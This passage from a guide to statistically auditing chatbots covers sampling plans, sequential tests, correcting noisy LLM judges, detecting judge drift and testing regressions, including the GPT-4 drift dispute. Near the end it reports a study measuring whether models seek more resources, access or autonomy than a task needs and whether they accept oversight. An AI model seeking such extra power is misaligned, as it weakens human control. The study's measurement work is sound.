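The last column of the table shows what happens if the group saves work by writing only 33 questions and asking each four times. With an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so the 132 answers are equivalent to about 47 independent ones. The producer's risk rises from 4% to 16% and the consumer's from 10% to 25%. The exact chances depend on how failure rates vary between questions, which the column models with a beta distribution. A good chatbot can now fail because one question it handles badly produces four failures,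 and a bad one can pass because the 33 questions happen to miss its weak spots. For a pass-or-fail test, the group should write 132 questions and ask each once.

### Stopping early with Wald's test

If five of the first ten answers are failures, there is little point in collecting the other 122. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that checks the results after every item and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test compares how probable the results so far would be under the bad rate and under the good rate.

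For the voting group, the score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 5, because failures are five times as likely at 5% as at 1%. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. With a producer's risk of α and a consumer's risk of β, the test stops at two limits:

fail the chatbot at (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18

pass it at β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95 = 0.105

A chatbot that makes no mistakes passes after 55 answers, and each failure adds 40 to that number. It fails the test if it has two failures in the first nine answers or three in the first 49. On average, the test takes about 85 answers if the true failure rate is 1%, 71 if it is 5% and 29 if it is 10%, compared with 132 for the fixed plan. The reduction is smallest when the true rate lies between the good and bad rates. Near 2.5%, the test takes about 120 answers on average, and a single test can take many more, so the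 group should set a maximum in advance and say what happens if the test reaches it.

The questions must come in random order. If the group began with the polling-place questions, which fail most often, the test could fail the chatbot before reaching the easier ones. The limits also work only for this choice between two fixed rates. An auditor who simply recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every answer, and stops when it looks good, will be wrong far more than 5% of the time. (E-processes, covered with continuous monitoring, allow repeated checks in other situations.)

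Early stopping can also reduce the number of answers needed to estimate a rate. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly divides a benchmark into groups of similar questions and draws the next question from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. In tests of GPT-4o on three benchmarks, this method needed 20% to 40% fewer questions than the full sets for about the same accuracy, with a 95% guarantee.

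### Where the factory comparison breaks down

A factory lot is a finite batch of parts, each already good or defective when the inspector arrives. If the sample is bad, the factory can check the whole lot and remove the defects. A chatbot's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, so nobody can sort next month's answers in advance, and a failed audit can only lead to a warning, a repair or a withdrawal.

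Prompts also vary more than parts from one production line, which are more or less interchangeable, so a change in the mix of questions can decide whether a chatbot passes. A pass mark therefore means nothing without the sampling frame and the weights.

The chatbot can change during the test. Suppose it fails 1% of the time for the first 66 answers and, after an update, 9% of the time for the last 66. It has nearly a one in ten chance of passing, about the same as a chatbot with a constant failure rate of 5%. If all the answers came from the updated version, it would pass only 0.2% of the time. Collecting the answers quickly reduces this risk. Spreading them over a week increases it, though doing so helps the regular audit catch brief incidents.

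ISO 2859 is designed for a long series of lots from the same producer. For example, the buyer switches to stricter inspection after two rejections in five consecutive lots. A similar rule would suit a chatbot audited every week, because false verdicts accumulate over repeated tests. If the group tested a chatbot with a 1% failure rate on 132 new questions every week for half a year, it would have about a 69% chance of wrongly failing the chatbot at least once.

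### Who sets the tolerable rate?

The voting group chose the 1% and 5% limits itself. In industry, the customer may set the limit. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. A system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms had to be acceptably close on 70% of images, and a fraud detector had to catch 98% of frauds.

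The researchers bootstrap the test results and calculate a capability index, adapted from the Six Sigma method of quality control. For a failure rate, the index is the distance from the measured rate up to the limit, divided by the distance from the measured rate up to the top of the confidence interval. They rate a value below 1 as unacceptable and a value above 2 as excellent. With a measured rate of 10%, an interval reaching 13.7% and a limit of 15%, the voting group's chatbot would get about 1.3. But if the group quadrupled its panel and measured 10% again, the interval would be half as wide and the index would rise to 2.7, although the chatbot was no better. In a factory, the usual index divides by the variability of the product, which doesn't shrink when inspectors take more samples. An index above 1 does show that the whole interval lies below the limit, but how far it exceeds 1 depends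 on the sample size as well as the chatbot's quality.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to set the acceptable failure rate. They argue that the EU's AI Act and comparable frameworks require high-risk systems to be safe without stating what that rate is. Under their proposal, an authority first publishes a tolerable rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than the tolerable rate. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

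The proposal's greatest strength is that it separates estimating the failure rate from setting the pass mark. How many voters a chatbot may mislead is a political question, and today a developer can decide it without telling anyone, by choosing a benchmark and a threshold. If the number were published, others could repeat the test and contradict the certificate.

The proposed test is harder to defend for chatbots. It makes many small random changes to an input, records the model's confidence in its best wrong answer after each change, and fits a normal distribution to those scores to estimate how often the model would give a wrong answer. Chat products don't show users these scores. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that when the changes are typing errors, language models' scores often don't follow a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one check the estimates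 were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, which is encouraging, but an error that large is too big to test against a limit of one in a billion.

Sample size is another obstacle. The method combines results from many inputs using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution but gives wide margins. Even with no failures, it needs 600 answers to support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence, while the exact calculation needs 59. Supporting a rate below one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion inputs. Levy and Perl use that same limit in their example of an automatic braking system, but they call the example a proof of concept and leave a test on a real deployed system to future work.

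They acknowledge further weaknesses. Random changes can miss a narrow but catastrophic failure, so the test may certify an unsafe system. The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the agreed range, and it lapses whenever the developer materially updates the system. A chatbot that changes several times a year would therefore need frequent retesting, which gives weak products more chances to pass. Under the 132-answer plan, a vendor whose chatbot fails 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing once, but a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A regulator would therefore have to record every attempt, use new questions each time and make the pass mark stricter after a failure.

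## Scoring answers when the judge makes mistakes

The 132-answer pass mark was based on a judge who makes no mistakes. Suppose the voting group's judge is a language model that catches 90% of failing answers but also flags 5% of good ones. (These figures are invented, like the others for this group.) A chatbot that truly fails 1% of the time would then appear to fail almost 6% of the time. Its chance of passing would drop from 96% to about 5%, and a larger test would not help.

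### The scoring rule

The group's standard for a failure, "contains a false statement about voting procedures", is unclear for many answers. A chatbot may give the right deadline with a link to the wrong office, mention two different dates, or refuse to answer. Scoring such answers differently can more than double the failure rate, as the treatment of incomplete answers did in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test.

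A workable rule would be to fail any answer with a statement about voting procedures that contradicts that day's answer key. Refusals and omissions get their own codes, so readers who define failure differently can recount the failures. Each code needs one or two example answers, including borderline ones.

This rule fails long answers more often. If each statement had an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with two statements would fail 4% of the time and one with ten would fail 18% of the time. Longer answers would in fact give voters false statements more often, but a vendor could improve its score just by making its chatbot's answers shorter. The group should therefore also publish the average number of statements per answer.

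Two people should try the rule on about 50 old answers, discuss where they disagree, revise the wording and then freeze it. If the rule changes later, the group has to rescore the earlier answers.

### Blind raters and their agreement

A rater who expects chatbot A to be poor, or a new version to be better, may let that expectation decide borderline cases. To prevent this, software can remove the vendor's name and the date, and shuffle answers from all four chatbots and several weeks into one queue. Raters still need to know which law applied, so the software should show them the answer key for the right day without showing the date. It should also hide the model judge's verdict, because people tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. Some chatbots have a recognizable style, so the group can ask raters to guess the vendor. If they are right much more often than one time in four,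 the blinding is weak.

At least two people should score the same answers independently. Suppose each of them fails 10% of the answers and they agree on 95%. That sounds impressive, but two people who failed 10% at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the chance-corrected agreement is 0.13/0.18, or 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A low value usually means that the scoring rule is vague. A third person then settles the disagreements using official sources, and the group checks its model judge against the resulting human labels. Two raters can also misread the law in the same way, so an election official should review a sample of the answers on which they agreed.

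The group could calculate kappa between the judge and the human labels in the same way, but a high kappa doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate. The group's judge agrees with the human labels on 94.5% of answers, with a kappa of 0.74. Values above 0.61 count as "substantial" agreement on a common scale, but this judge would still measure a true failure rate of 10% as 13.5%.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to test the common practice of reporting that a judge agrees closely with human raters and then analyzing its scores as if they were human ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, even with a kappa of 0.81, the false-alarm rate could be about 37% instead of the intended 5%. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. The likely reason is that a judge with little random noise but a steady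 bias produces small, consistent differences, which easily come out as statistically significant.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

Sensitivity is the share of failing answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. The group's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The flagged answers consist of failures that the judge caught and good answers that it flagged by mistake:

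observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With a true rate of 10%, this is 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the group, that is 0.085/0.85, or 10%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

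The denominator is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by J also magnifies every error in the numerator, by 18% when J is 0.85 and more than threefold when it is 0.3.

When failures are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity because nearly all the answers are good. If the judge's true specificity were 0.93 and the group used 0.95, the group would report a failure rate of 12.1% instead of 10%. Overestimating sensitivity by the same two points would change the result only to 9.8%.

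### Uncertain accuracy figures

The group knows its judge's accuracy only from a sample. Suppose people label 200 answers and find 20 failures. The sensitivity then rests on 20 answers and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, while the specificity rests on 180 and has one of 1.6. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include both in the variance of the corrected rate:

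variance = [V + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

V is the variance of the observed rate, t the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The labeled sample contains m₁ failing answers and m₀ good ones.

If the group treated the accuracy figures as exact, its standard error would be 2.3 points and its 95% interval would run from 5.5% to 14.5%. Including their uncertainty raises the standard error to 3.0 points and widens the interval to 4.1% to 15.9%. This assumes that the judge's mistakes on two answers to the same question are independent. If they aren't, the interval should be wider still. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong one when calculating each accuracy figure, so that a perfect record on a few labels isn't treated as certainty.

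One test of the method used a simulated judge that passed 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 answers to score and 200 human labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true accuracy levels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracy levels where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers, the corrected intervals contained the true win rates of six models 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

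With intervals that wide, the judge may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues compared the corrected scores with a simple average of the human labels used for the correction. On Chatbot Arena, the human labels alone were more precise than the corrected scores from any of seven model judges, even with unlimited judged answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a corrected judge was more precise. For a failure rate near 10%, their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on passing and failing answers must get about 93% of verdicts right before its corrected scores are more precise than the human labels alone.

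### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more economical method in 2023. Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures the judge's average error on a random sample of the answers and subtracts it:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabeled answers − (judge's rate − human rate) on labeled answers

Suppose people label 100 of 400 answers and mark 10 as failures, while the judge flags 14 of the same 100 and 13% of the other 300. On the labeled answers, the judge's failure rate is 4 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 13% − 4% = 9%.

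A tuned version chooses how much to trust the judge:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabeled answers − judge's rate on labeled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 removes the judge's influence. For the group's judge, the best value here is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 9.5%. The judge flagged a slightly larger share of the labeled answers than of the rest, so the labeled sample probably contains slightly too many failures. The formula lowers the human rate to correct for this.

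Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variances of these methods. For the group's judge, 100 human labels and independent answers, their formulas give these standard errors:

| Method | 400 answers in total | 10,000 answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |
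| Prediction-powered inference | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Tuned version | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |

With only 400 answers, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that the tuned version is at least as precise as the other two in large samples, and the gap is widest for poor judges. In simulations with 2,000 items and a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones. On Chatbot Arena comparisons with 10% of votes labeled, the tuned 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information.

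The number of labels saved depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo gives the formula, in which N is the total number of answers and n the number with human labels:

equivalent number of human labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

The group's judge has a ρ² of 0.56, so labeling 100 of 400 answers is as informative as labeling 172 without the judge. Labeling 100 of 10,000 answers is as informative as labeling 223, and having the judge score more answers can't raise this above 226. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each label about as informative as 1.5 labels without the judge, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2.

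The method requires staff to label a random sample of answers. If they labeled only the answers that looked suspicious, the judge's average error on those would be a poor estimate of its error on the rest. The group also cannot use the same labels to tune the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels for each condition, with 15 as the minimum. If a chatbot fails 10% of the time, 30 labels would include only about three failures, so the voting group needs considerably more.

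Under those conditions, a small sample of human labels can correct even a hidden bias. In an example Arawjo constructed, a judge that favors long texts compares two versions of a writing tool on 60 items. The plainer version is truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's scores put it 0.08 points behind. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected lead is 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, so an agreement check would not have revealed the bias.

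### Fresh labels or old ones

Labeling 100 answers from each chatbot every week takes a lot of work, so the group may want to label a batch once and reuse it. Prediction-powered inference then gives a wrong estimate if the failure rate changes. Suppose the labels date from a week when a chatbot failed 10% of the time, and it now fails 20%. The judge flags 22% of the new answers. Subtracting the old error of 3.5 points gives 18.5%. The tuned version gives a worse estimate, about 15.6% with many judged answers, because it pulls the estimate towards the 10% failure rate in the old human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 20%.

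Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer the older Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. Their recommendation doesn't conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, who assumed that the labeled answers were a random sample of the answers being studied. The group should use tuned prediction-powered inference if it labels a random sample each week, and Rogan–Gladen if it reuses the same labeled answers.

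Reusing a set still assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, for every week and every chatbot.

### A judge that is harsher on one vendor

That assumption can fail because vendors' chatbots write differently. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of vendor A's good answers, which are short and direct, and 9% of vendor B's, which are long and full of caveats. Its sensitivity is 0.90 for both vendors, and both chatbots truly fail 10% of the time.

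| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Rate according to the judge | 13.5% | 17.1% |
| Corrected with vendor A's accuracy figures | 10% | 14.2% |
| Corrected with each vendor's own figures | 10% | 10% |

The 3.6-point gap between the vendors comes entirely from the judge's errors. Correcting both vendors' scores with the same accuracy figures widens it to 4.2 points, because the correction divides the gap by J.

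Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison. The study compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on benchmark questions with known answers, which made it possible to check every estimate. On the biology questions, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

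| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared accuracy figures | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate figures | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model clearly ahead. Only the last method put Gemma clearly ahead, and even its interval did not contain the true value. This judge was very poor, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

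Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with intervals, before sharing any accuracy figures. This check would have revealed the biology problem, but it can miss others. On the mathematics questions, the two models' values of J were statistically compatible and the models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The voting group would also have too few labels to run this check reliably. With 90 good answers labeled per vendor, it would usually miss a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 9%, because the standard error of that difference is 3.8 points. It would need about 630 good answers from each vendor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It is safer to assume that the judge's error rates differ between vendors, label a random sample of answers from each, and correct each chatbot's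 score using its own labels.

### A pass mark for a noisy judge

A pass mark needs a separate adjustment for the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags. For the group's judge, a 5% limit becomes 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 9.25%. The test then lowers that limit by a safety margin to allow for chance error in the judged answers and in both accuracy figures. The chatbot passes if the judge flags a smaller share than the lowered limit.

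The test keeps the risk of passing a bad model near 5%, but it can reject many good ones. Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of the time, people label 400 of its answers, and the judge scores 2,000 more. The lowered limit is about 6.9%, and the chatbot passes roughly three times in four. If the group tested only the 400 human labels, the chatbot would pass almost every time. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps, and this case is far from meeting it. When failures are this rare, the 400 human labels alone measure the failure rate with a standard error of about 0.5 points, while the judge's false-positive rate, estimated from the same labels, has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

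The paper's simulations used a more favorable setting, with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers. The judge-based test beat the human-only one when the judge was good, and prediction-powered methods usually beat both. A test given the judge's exact accuracy did best, so having to estimate that accuracy causes much of the loss. The paper describes its 5% limit as a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only as the numbers of labeled failures and passes grow, so the group shouldn't rely on that limit for a chatbot that rarely fails.

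### When the judge changes during the audit

The model judge is usually a commercial service too, and its maker can update it without notice. If an update raised the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags from 5% to 9%, the share of all answers flagged could rise from 13.5% to 17.1% in a week, even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the chatbot from changes in the judge using anchor items, a fixed set of old answers with human labels. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Changes to the chatbot can't affect these answers, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

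Li runs two monitors side by side, one on new answers and one on the anchors. Both use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that an auditor can check after every observation without raising the false-alarm rate above its limit. (An ordinary z-test, repeated after every anchor score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.) The rule for assigning an alarm uses a waiting period, which was 300 items in the main results:

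- If neither monitor raises an alarm, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the other monitor, or within 300 items after it, the judge has changed.
- If the monitor on new answers raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet for the next 300 items, the system under test has changed.

The waiting period is necessary because a changed judge affects both monitors, and the one on new answers may react first.

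Li tested this on two datasets with human ratings, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. In each run of 1,200 items, the judge switched after item 300 from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scores slightly more generously. The number of anchors decided whether the monitor noticed:

| Anchor items | How often the judge rescored one | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
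| 200 | Every 5 items | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 50 | Every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

Even with 200 anchors, the alarm typically came about 500 items after the switch. In another comparison in the paper, the detection rate on the assistant answers is 97% instead of 100%, perhaps because that comparison leaves out alarms that came before the switch. The rule never classified this judge update as a change in the system, but this was an easy test because the monitor on new answers reacts only to falling scores, and the new judge gave higher scores.

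A stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores, was a harder test. The rule attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 runs on summaries. With a waiting period of 50 items, the count for assistant answers fell to 91.

In half of those 120 runs, the system had also become worse. The rule is designed to return "judge" in these cases too, because an alarm from a changed judge is no longer trustworthy. For the voting group, a "judge" result is therefore a reason to stop and recalibrate, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot has become worse. When only the system had changed, the rule correctly identified the system in 41 of 60 runs on assistant answers, missed the change in 17 and wrongly returned "judge" in 2.

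Anchors also become outdated if the group changes its scoring rule, because the old human labels no longer apply. A change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as mail ballots, may not shift the average over all anchors enough to raise an alarm.

Because the voting group scores in weekly batches, it could rescore all its anchors before each batch. Suppose seven verdicts have flipped from pass to fail since the week before and none from fail to pass. If flips in both directions were equally likely, all seven would go the same way only 1.6% of the time. The group should then hold back that week's results and measure the judge's accuracy again.

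### Storing the answers and rescoring them

A simpler remedy is to have the same version of the judge score the answers from two weeks on the same day, in random order, which the group can do because it saves every answer. In the update example, last week's answers would also get 17.1%, and the apparent regression would disappear. The difference between the old and new scores for the same answers also shows how much the judge has changed, without human labels.

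The judge must use the answer key from the day the chatbot gave each answer. If it searched the web instead, it might fail an old answer for giving a deadline that was correct at the time. Rescoring everything each week would soon be expensive, since half a year of audits produces about 41,600 answers. Rescoring one baseline week each time only doubles the cost of scoring the current week.

Rescoring makes the two weeks comparable but doesn't correct the measured failure rate, so the chatbot would still appear to fail 17.1% of the time in both. It also doesn't remove the judge's bias about style. If a vendor's new model writes longer answers and the judge wrongly flags long answers more often, the new week will look worse whichever version of the judge scores both weeks. Correcting this bias requires human labels from both weeks.

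## Testing whether a chatbot got worse between two dates

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one of the voting group's chatbots fails on 40 of 400 answers in one week and 56 of 400 a month later. Its measured failure rate has risen from 10% to 14%. How good this is as evidence that the chatbot got worse depends on whether the group asked the same questions both times and on how it analyzes the answers.

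### Comparing prompt by prompt

In a paired comparison, the auditor asks the same questions on both dates and analyzes the change for each question. Suppose 168 of the 200 questions have the same number of failures in both weeks, 24 have one more and 8 have one fewer. Each question gets two answers per week, so one extra failure raises its failure rate by 50 percentage points. The average increase is 4 points, and the 200 changes have a standard deviation of 19.6 points. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points, so the chatbot very probably got worse on these questions.

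An analyst with only the two totals would have to treat them as unrelated samples. The standard error would then be 2.9 points and the interval would be −1.7 to 9.7, so the same answers would look compatible with no change.

With a fixed panel, differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel, and Miller gives a formula for the variance that remains:

variance of the change = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

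Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors on the two dates, and r is the correlation between the two sets of results across prompts. If nothing has changed, the group has s₁ = s₂ = 1.9 points and r = 0.75. The last term removes three quarters of the variance, and the standard error of the difference falls from 2.7 points to 1.3.

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a design detects with a given power. With the 80% power and two-sided 5% test used here, it is 2.8 standard errors. An estimated change must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for the estimate to be significant 80% of the time.

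| Design, 200 prompts | Standard error of the change | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts on each date, two answers each | 2.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Same prompts, two answers each | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Same prompts, compared with the average of four earlier weeks | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Same prompts, eight answers each on both dates | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |

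Even with a fixed panel, the failure rate has to rise from 10% to 13.8% before the group can count on detecting the change. It would detect a 2-point rise only about a third of the time. Using four earlier weeks as the baseline requires no extra testing, but it assumes that the chatbot didn't change during those weeks.

These figures also assume that questions and repeats are independent, that the group used the same product settings and judge on both dates, and that the answer key was correct on each date. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only to one pair of dates chosen in advance. Picking the worst of ten weeks requires the methods for continuous monitoring.

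### Updates that help some prompts and hurt others

The planned standard error of 1.3 points assumes that each question's failure rate stays the same. Suppose an update makes the chatbot always fail eight questions it used to get right, and always pass eight it used to fail. The average hasn't changed, so no test of the average can detect the update. But for a claim about all questions like these 200, the standard error rises to 2.4 points, because a different 200 might have included more questions that the chatbot has started to fail. A standard error calculated from the actual change on each prompt already includes this extra uncertainty.

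The group can look for such updates by counting the questions that went from two passes to two failures, or the reverse. If the chatbot had not changed, chance would produce two or three such reversals among 200 questions (again assuming that failure rates follow a beta distribution). The update in the example would produce about 18.

With one answer per question on each date, only the questions whose verdict flipped are evidence of whether the chatbot got better or worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If a model is neither better nor worse overall, flips from right to wrong are as likely as flips from wrong to right, so the probability of a lopsided split is the same as for tosses of a fair coin.

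In a test of versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions, rerunning the unchanged model flipped 1.3% of verdicts, and supposedly harmless changes of hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%. Two versions run at reduced numerical precision each flipped about 9%, but one had no measurable loss of accuracy while the other had a clearly significant loss of 0.8 percentage points. A high flip rate is therefore not evidence of a regression by itself, but it makes a real one harder to detect, because the standard error of the change in accuracy is roughly √(flip rate / number of questions).

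Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. In their trial, this cut one benchmark nearly in half but lost 11% to 14% of the flips. The voting group should keep its easy questions, since it also wants to know the failure rate, and an update could make the chatbot fail a question it has never failed before.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known claim that a chatbot got worse came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions through its API, so the researchers could send the same prompts to each. They set the temperature to 0.1, and the revised study covered eight tasks. GPT-4's results included these:

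| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answering opinion survey questions instead of declining | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Multi-step questions, using a Wikipedia search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |

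GPT-3.5 sometimes improved instead, for example from 49.6% to 76.2% on prime numbers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the update must have corrected some mistakes while adding others.

The models' behavior had clearly changed. When the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed.

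Many readers of the study's first version, in July 2023, concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes this. It distinguishes a model's capabilities from its behavior, meaning what it does with a particular prompt. Companies regularly adjust behavior through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which can suppress an ability without removing it.

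The first version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so much of the apparent collapse in accuracy was a change in the default guess.

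Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. These composites were much easier than the critique's, so the new scores support the original finding less than they seem to. The critique had left out numbers with any factor below 30, while the revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. Calling those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. GPT-4's 84% is therefore weak evidence that it could test for primes, even though it may not have used that rule.

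The coding score fell because the June version put quotation marks around its code, which made the judging website reject it. The prompt had asked for the code only, so this was a problem for anyone whose software ran the output directly, but it wasn't a loss of programming skill. The rise to 70% is uncertain too, because it amounts to nine more problems solved out of 50, and the totals don't show how many problems improved and how many got worse. If nine improved and none got worse, chance would produce a split that lopsided only 0.4% of the time. If 15 improved and six got worse, it would do so 8% of the time.

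In another test, GPT-4's compliance with an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalized the first letter. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Most importantly, the voting group should vary the correct answers. If "yes" were correct for every identification question, a chatbot that started saying yes to everything would appear to improve. The group already codes refusals separately, and it should do the same with formatting problems. It can then report that voters get false information more often without claiming that the model has lost knowledge, which answers alone can't establish.

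### Testing an unchanged model

Any comparison over time needs the kind of check that the two reruns of GPT-3.5 provided on a small scale. Kaplan (2026) applies that check systematically in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests. The study used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase.

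The main test measured self-interest by checking whether a model declines offers of more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. It had 30 question stems, each worded six ways, for 180 prompts. Another language model classified the answers. Kaplan resampled whole stems to calculate the confidence intervals. Two further sets of questions tested whether the models accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests.

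Each version of a model answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. Across 40 such comparisons on self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the comparisons, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate.

To check that the test could also detect real changes, Kaplan changed the models by training them further on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Kaplan compared each resulting model with the same model trained only on the correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from that of extra training.

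In comparisons where little or no drift appeared, the smallest detectable change on self-interest ranged from 2.5 to 10.8 points. It was lowest for Qwen with reasoning on, which varied little because it gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. Llama gave the desired answer only about 63% of the time. Detecting a 5-point change in Llama, or in Qwen with reasoning off, would take 50 to 140 stems. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding stems would improve precision far more than improving the classifier.

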